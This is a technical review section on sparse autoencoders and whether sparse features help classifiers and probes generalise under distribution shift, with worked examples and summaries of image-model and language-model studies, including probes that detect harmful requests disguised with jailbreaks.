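Neither masks nor sparse heads can separate two properties that share a feature. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by rewriting a trained network's activations (the numbers it computes at some layer) as a few entries from a long list of features, without changing the network. In this section, a feature is active if it is non-zero on a given input, and a head uses a feature if it gives that feature non-zero weight.

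### A dictionary of directions

Let $x$ be the activations at one layer. The autoencoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz,$$

where $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and each column of $D$ is the direction in the network's activations that the feature stands for. Together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

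$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the activations. The second is an L1 penalty on the features instead of on a head's weights. The top-k variant drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Neither version needs labels.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The activations $(3,4)$ equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. With $\lambda=0.1$, using two features gives a loss of 0.7 and using one gives 0.5, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also shrinks that feature's value from 5 to 4.95, where the loss is lowest. If the encoder gives the three features values of 3, 4 and 5, a top-k autoencoder with $k=1$ keeps only the 5 and reconstructs the activations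 exactly.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might supply the privileged set of features that the argument for minimality assumes and raw pixels lack. A head could then use the feature for cows and leave out the one for pasture. Because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, nobody chose its features to make a particular rule look sparse.

The same example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first direction represents a cow and the second represents pasture, and the two usually occur together in the proportion 3 to 4. The sparsest code is a single feature for a cow on pasture. A head that uses only this feature is as sparse as possible but still depends on the background. A core feature and a shortcut occur together in training almost by definition, so the autoencoder may well merge them.

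### Image classifiers on shifted data

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these features help image classifiers transfer. The researchers trained autoencoders on the final outputs of three pretrained image encoders, using ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They then fitted one linear classifier to the autoencoder's features and another to the original outputs. For DINOv2, the strongest encoder, the autoencoder turned 1,536 numbers into 12,288 features.

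The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and on four shifted test sets, with a plain average of those four in the last column. "Hard photographs" are natural images that other researchers selected because classifiers get them wrong. The first four rows are methods for fine-tuning a pretrained model.

| Method | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Artistic renditions | Shifted average |
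|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 72.7% | 65.6% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 76.3% | 60.0% |
| WiSE-FT | 73.9% | 66.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 77.1% | 60.8% |
| LP-FT | 71.7% | 62.7% | 43.4% | 40.5% | 69.8% | 54.1% |
| FLYP | 73.3% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 49.4% | 77.1% | 60.3% |
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| DINOv2, autoencoder features | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
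| CLIP | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| CLIP, autoencoder features | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| ResNet | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| ResNet, autoencoder features | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% | 29.4% |

Olson and colleagues report mixed results, although they conclude that sparse autoencoder features improve generalisation. With DINOv2, the features raise accuracy on three of the four shifted sets, by up to 3.6 points, but lower it by 8.8 points on artistic renditions. With ResNet, accuracy falls on all four. Average accuracy across the shifted sets is lower with autoencoder features for every encoder. CLIP's results are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on fewer features helps transfer, because the autoencoder raises accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 2.2 points while slightly lowering the average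 on the shifted sets.

All four fine-tuning methods beat the DINOv2 autoencoder on artistic renditions but lose to it on the other shifted sets. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is about ten points lower than DINOv2's, so the comparison mostly reflects how good each model was to begin with.

The experimenters also varied the sparsity penalty. DINOv2's accuracy on shifted data held up across a wide range of penalties, but CLIP's fell when the features became very sparse. With no penalty, accuracy was about the same as with the original outputs, so the larger number of features doesn't explain DINOv2's gains by itself, and the penalty probably contributed. On ordinary ImageNet, they also fitted the classifier to the encoder's values before the step that sets some of them to zero. This improved accuracy for the sparsest autoencoders, which suggests that the zeros had removed useful information.

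There is better evidence that some features match recognisable concepts. At one late layer of DINOv2, 90 features were each active on every ImageNet class in some broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on no class outside it. None of the network's original coordinates, at any layer, covered three quarters of such a group. But those 90 are less than 1% of the dictionary's 12,288 features, and a feature for whales can still respond to the sea around them.

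### Features shared between domains

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, used autoencoders to study transfer instead of trying to improve it. They trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles. In one comparison, adding clipart, paintings and other styles to natural photographs raised accuracy on sketches of certain classes from 19.5% to 30.1%, although neither model had seen those sketches in training.

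To see what had changed inside the models, they trained an autoencoder on the image embeddings. For each class, they listed the $k$ most important features in each of two domains and measured the lists' average overlap for $k$ from 5 to 20. With more styles in the training data, the overlap rose by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches. These figures come from models trained on a different base collection of photographs, because the autoencoders extracted poor features from the models in the first comparison.

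This finding supports the idea that a model transfers better when it represents a sketched dog and a photographed dog with the same features. It doesn't test whether fewer features are better, because $k$ is fixed in advance. More varied training data caused both the overlap and the better accuracy, so the finding supports the argument for diversity at least as well.

Overlap in the final embeddings is also not enough for transfer. Kempf and colleagues trained a model on images in several styles and on some classes of Quickdraw, a collection of very simple line drawings. The model correctly classified 50.7% of drawings from the classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% from the others. Removing every mention of style from the training captions brought the embeddings of drawings and other images closer together, but accuracy on the classes it had not seen as drawings was only 0.7%. Earlier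 layers still processed drawings largely separately from other images, which an autoencoder trained on the final embeddings would not reveal.

### Probes on language models

Research on language models has tested more directly whether relying on fewer features helps transfer. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property of a text from a model's activations. A dense probe uses all the activations, while a sparse probe uses a few autoencoder features. If minimality helps, the sparse probe should lose less accuracy than the dense one on texts from an unseen domain.

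In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes for 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each sparse probe, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average value differed between the two classes, kept the top $k$ and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty. Their dense baselines included an L2-penalised logistic regression on the raw activations.

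They then tested whether sparse probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and sparse probes together. Adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score under ordinary conditions and did not improve it when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

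Eight of the tasks had a shifted test set of 300 examples. For three, the experimenters changed the language of the texts. For another three, they altered the form of people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used existing, harder versions of grammar and logic tests. The experimenters could not fairly choose between methods using validation data from the original distribution, so they compared a single type of sparse probe with the dense logistic regression. The sparse probe often transferred worse.

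Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect the phrase "living room" using a single autoencoder feature that seemed specific to it. The feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text, where 0.5 is chance. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. A probe using only this feature would look ideal in training, with no obvious shortcut, and still fail after translation.

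They also tested whether spurious features were the main problem. For three tasks, they had another language model rank the top eight features by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on questions and answers. The paper's text gives an increase of 0.077 for a task about politicians, but they conclude that this task needs all eight features, so the change was presumably a decrease. Removing irrelevant features can help a little, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

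On tests without distribution shift, probes were more accurate when they could use more features and when the autoencoder allowed more features to be active at once. This doesn't show that more features help transfer, but it makes a very small $k$ hard to justify.

In a grammar dataset where about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong, a single feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than a 128-feature sparse probe, which in turn beat the dense probe. But all three were about equally accurate over the whole corrected test set, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It was less influenced by the wrong labels, and probably by the correct ones too.

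### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached similar results on a task they chose because they expected sparse features to help. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user was asking a chat model for something harmful. A harmful request kept that label even if the user had disguised it with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model comply.

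The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests had one of four jailbreaks attached. Other prompts asked for a harmless task on harmful text, such as counting its words. The 3,850 shifted examples came from different datasets and used two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms. A probe that had learned to recognise particular jailbreaks or alarming vocabulary would do badly on the shifted examples.

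The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes with a single feature could not fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, sparse probes were nearly perfect on the original distribution, but their performance fell more on the shifted data than the dense probe's did. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected a lower-capacity probe to pick up fewer minor spurious cues.

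The dense probe was so close to perfect that sparse probes could match it or do worse, but could hardly do better. The result still shows that a probe can use every available direction without being fragile.

While inspecting the autoencoder's features, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was one of the best predictors, because only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned them and transferred less well. Here the autoencoder helped people find shortcuts, which is different from using its features in the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that similar flaws could be found with a dense probe, by looking at which words in other texts it responded to most strongly.

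### Lost information and bad dictionaries

A sparse probe can fail because it uses too few features or because the features are poor. Smith and colleagues partly separated these causes by training a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat x$. Because $\hat x=Dz$, a weight vector $w$ on the reconstruction is equivalent to weights $D^\top w$ on the features. With the three directions above, $w=(1,0)$ gives weights of 1, 0 and 0.6. In a real dictionary, such a probe uses nearly every feature, so any drop in performance compared with a probe on the original activations comes from the autoencoder.

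The loss was only 0.0018 on test data from the original distribution, but 0.048 on the shifted data. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered for new ones. Sparse probes lack this information even before anyone limits how many features they use.

The autoencoder's training data explain part of the gap between sparse and dense probes. The original autoencoder was trained on a chat model's activations, but the model was reading ordinary text formatted as user prompts rather than real conversations. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data reduced its reconstruction loss on shifted prompts from 0.048 to 0.039 and closed about half of the gap. Training new autoencoders entirely on chat data did no better. Using sparse features in a new domain may therefore require knowing something about that domain when training the autoencoder.

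A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from known features and tested whether autoencoders could find them. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. A probe that uses a few features from such an autoencoder is sparse in the wrong coordinates, so the argument for minimality hardly applies to it. Kantamneni and colleagues' follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

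Splitting and merging make the problem worse. The "living room" feature may be one of several that divide the concept by language, in which case the others would not help a probe fit English data. The gaps that Chanin et al. found, where a feature stays inactive even though its property is present, may not hurt performance in training if a second feature covers them and the probe uses both. They become a problem when the new domain contains more of the missed cases.

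### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that dense linear probes also have a weakness, which better dictionaries could avoid. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at a time.

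The three directions above illustrate the weakness. A linear probe for the first feature should be unaffected by the other two, but that requires weights of zero. Suppose that in training the first and second features each appear only with the third. The weights $(1,-0.75)$ then work perfectly, because the third feature doesn't affect the score, and the score is positive whenever the first is present. But if a new input contains the first feature at strength 1 and the second at strength 2, the score is $1-1.5=-0.5$, and the probe wrongly classifies the first feature as absent.

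A sparse code can avoid such mistakes if the network has enough dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts, of which 100 are present at once. Up to constant factors, a method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. In the example, two dimensions are too few for either method. The new input is $(1,2)$, and the explanation with the lowest L1 penalty uses 0.67 of the second feature, 1.67 of the third and none of the first.

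In their simulations, autoencoders also failed on new combinations of concepts. One possible cause was the encoder, which computes all the features in a single step and may have learned which concepts usually occur together. The experimenters replaced it with an algorithm that finds the best sparse code separately for each input, but this didn't eliminate the failures when they kept the autoencoder's dictionary. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every scale they tested, so the main problem was the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary.

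This is the best argument that the negative results come from today's dictionaries rather than from sparsity itself. But nobody has the true dictionary outside a simulation, and the older dictionary-learning methods that worked better at small scale also failed when there were many concepts. On activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using a learned dictionary and solving for each input's features separately beat probes on the raw activations. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, this method beat top-k autoencoders on all eight datasets, but they are a weaker baseline than probes on the raw activations.

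### The strength of the dense baseline

Some earlier successes for sparse probes depended on the baseline used for comparison. In 2024, Bricken and others reported a slight advantage for autoencoder features on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value across the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues normally used only the last token (a word or part of a word).

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried the same pooling on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which the sparse probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the dense probe a comparable improvement by letting it learn which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. According to their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, early gains for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

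The vision results need the same caution. Olson and colleagues trained their linear classifiers with identical settings on both kinds of input and note that more tuning might have improved the baselines. The choice of settings could easily explain a gain of half a point on new photographs.

Even a perfect dictionary might not have changed the outcome for language models. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind report, argued that the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers generalise better if they depend on a small set of concepts "in a reasonable ontology". This is almost exactly the minimality hypothesis. Marks considered the arguments for it fairly weak and saw the results as evidence against it more than against autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the autoencoders had not found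 the right concepts. The reconstruction test supports that reply, since information was lost even when a probe could use every feature. The experiments are therefore only moderate evidence against the idea that relying on fewer features helps when the features are good.

Marks thinks a fairer use of the features is to let a person decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and others removed gender-related features from a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, without needing labelled data in which gender and occupation were unrelated. A simpler method, deleting gendered words, later did well on the same task, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder added. Either way, the person chooses features by what they mean, not by how many the classifier uses.

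### Unfamiliar inputs activate more features

Whether a classifier should use few features is a separate question from how many features an unfamiliar input activates. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unfamiliar inputs activate more features than familiar ones, although one might expect them to activate fewer because they contain fewer of the patterns that the model has learned.

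They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without spelling mistakes and fitted autoencoders to its activations on the same stories. They then put a one-character typo into a growing share of the words in new stories and counted the different features active over each text. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text at the layer they report. Each token was a single character, so the typos could not change how words were split into tokens.

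The count also rose in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the researchers added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Typos in 5% of the words lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

Suresh and colleagues call the additional features "spurious concepts", meaning that the input does not contain what they normally stand for. These features do not necessarily predict a label in one domain and fail in another, which is a different sense of "spurious". They may not even reflect what the network is doing, because an autoencoder trained on clean text has no direction for a misspelt word and may have to approximate the unfamiliar activations with a mixture of other features. In the example above, a dictionary with only the first two directions would need two features to describe $(3,4)$, while the full dictionary needs one.

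The researchers used the pattern to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their score adds the reconstruction error, divided by its usual size, to

$$\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. With natural logarithms, a feature that is active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 for each unit of activation, and one that is active on half of them adds nothing. Fine-tuning the small model on high-scoring texts made it more robust to typos than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth, with a loss more than 3% lower. The improvement came from training on less familiar text, without any limit on the number of features.

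More typos led to both more active features and more errors, but this doesn't show that the additional features caused the errors, or that suppressing them would help. The direction of the effect may also depend on what is counted. The raw activations could contain more near-zero values even as more dictionary features become active, because the two counts use different coordinates. A top-k autoencoder would fix the number of active features for each token, although the number of different features over a whole text could still change. Suresh and colleagues used only autoencoders with an L1 penalty, because their method needs a count that can vary.
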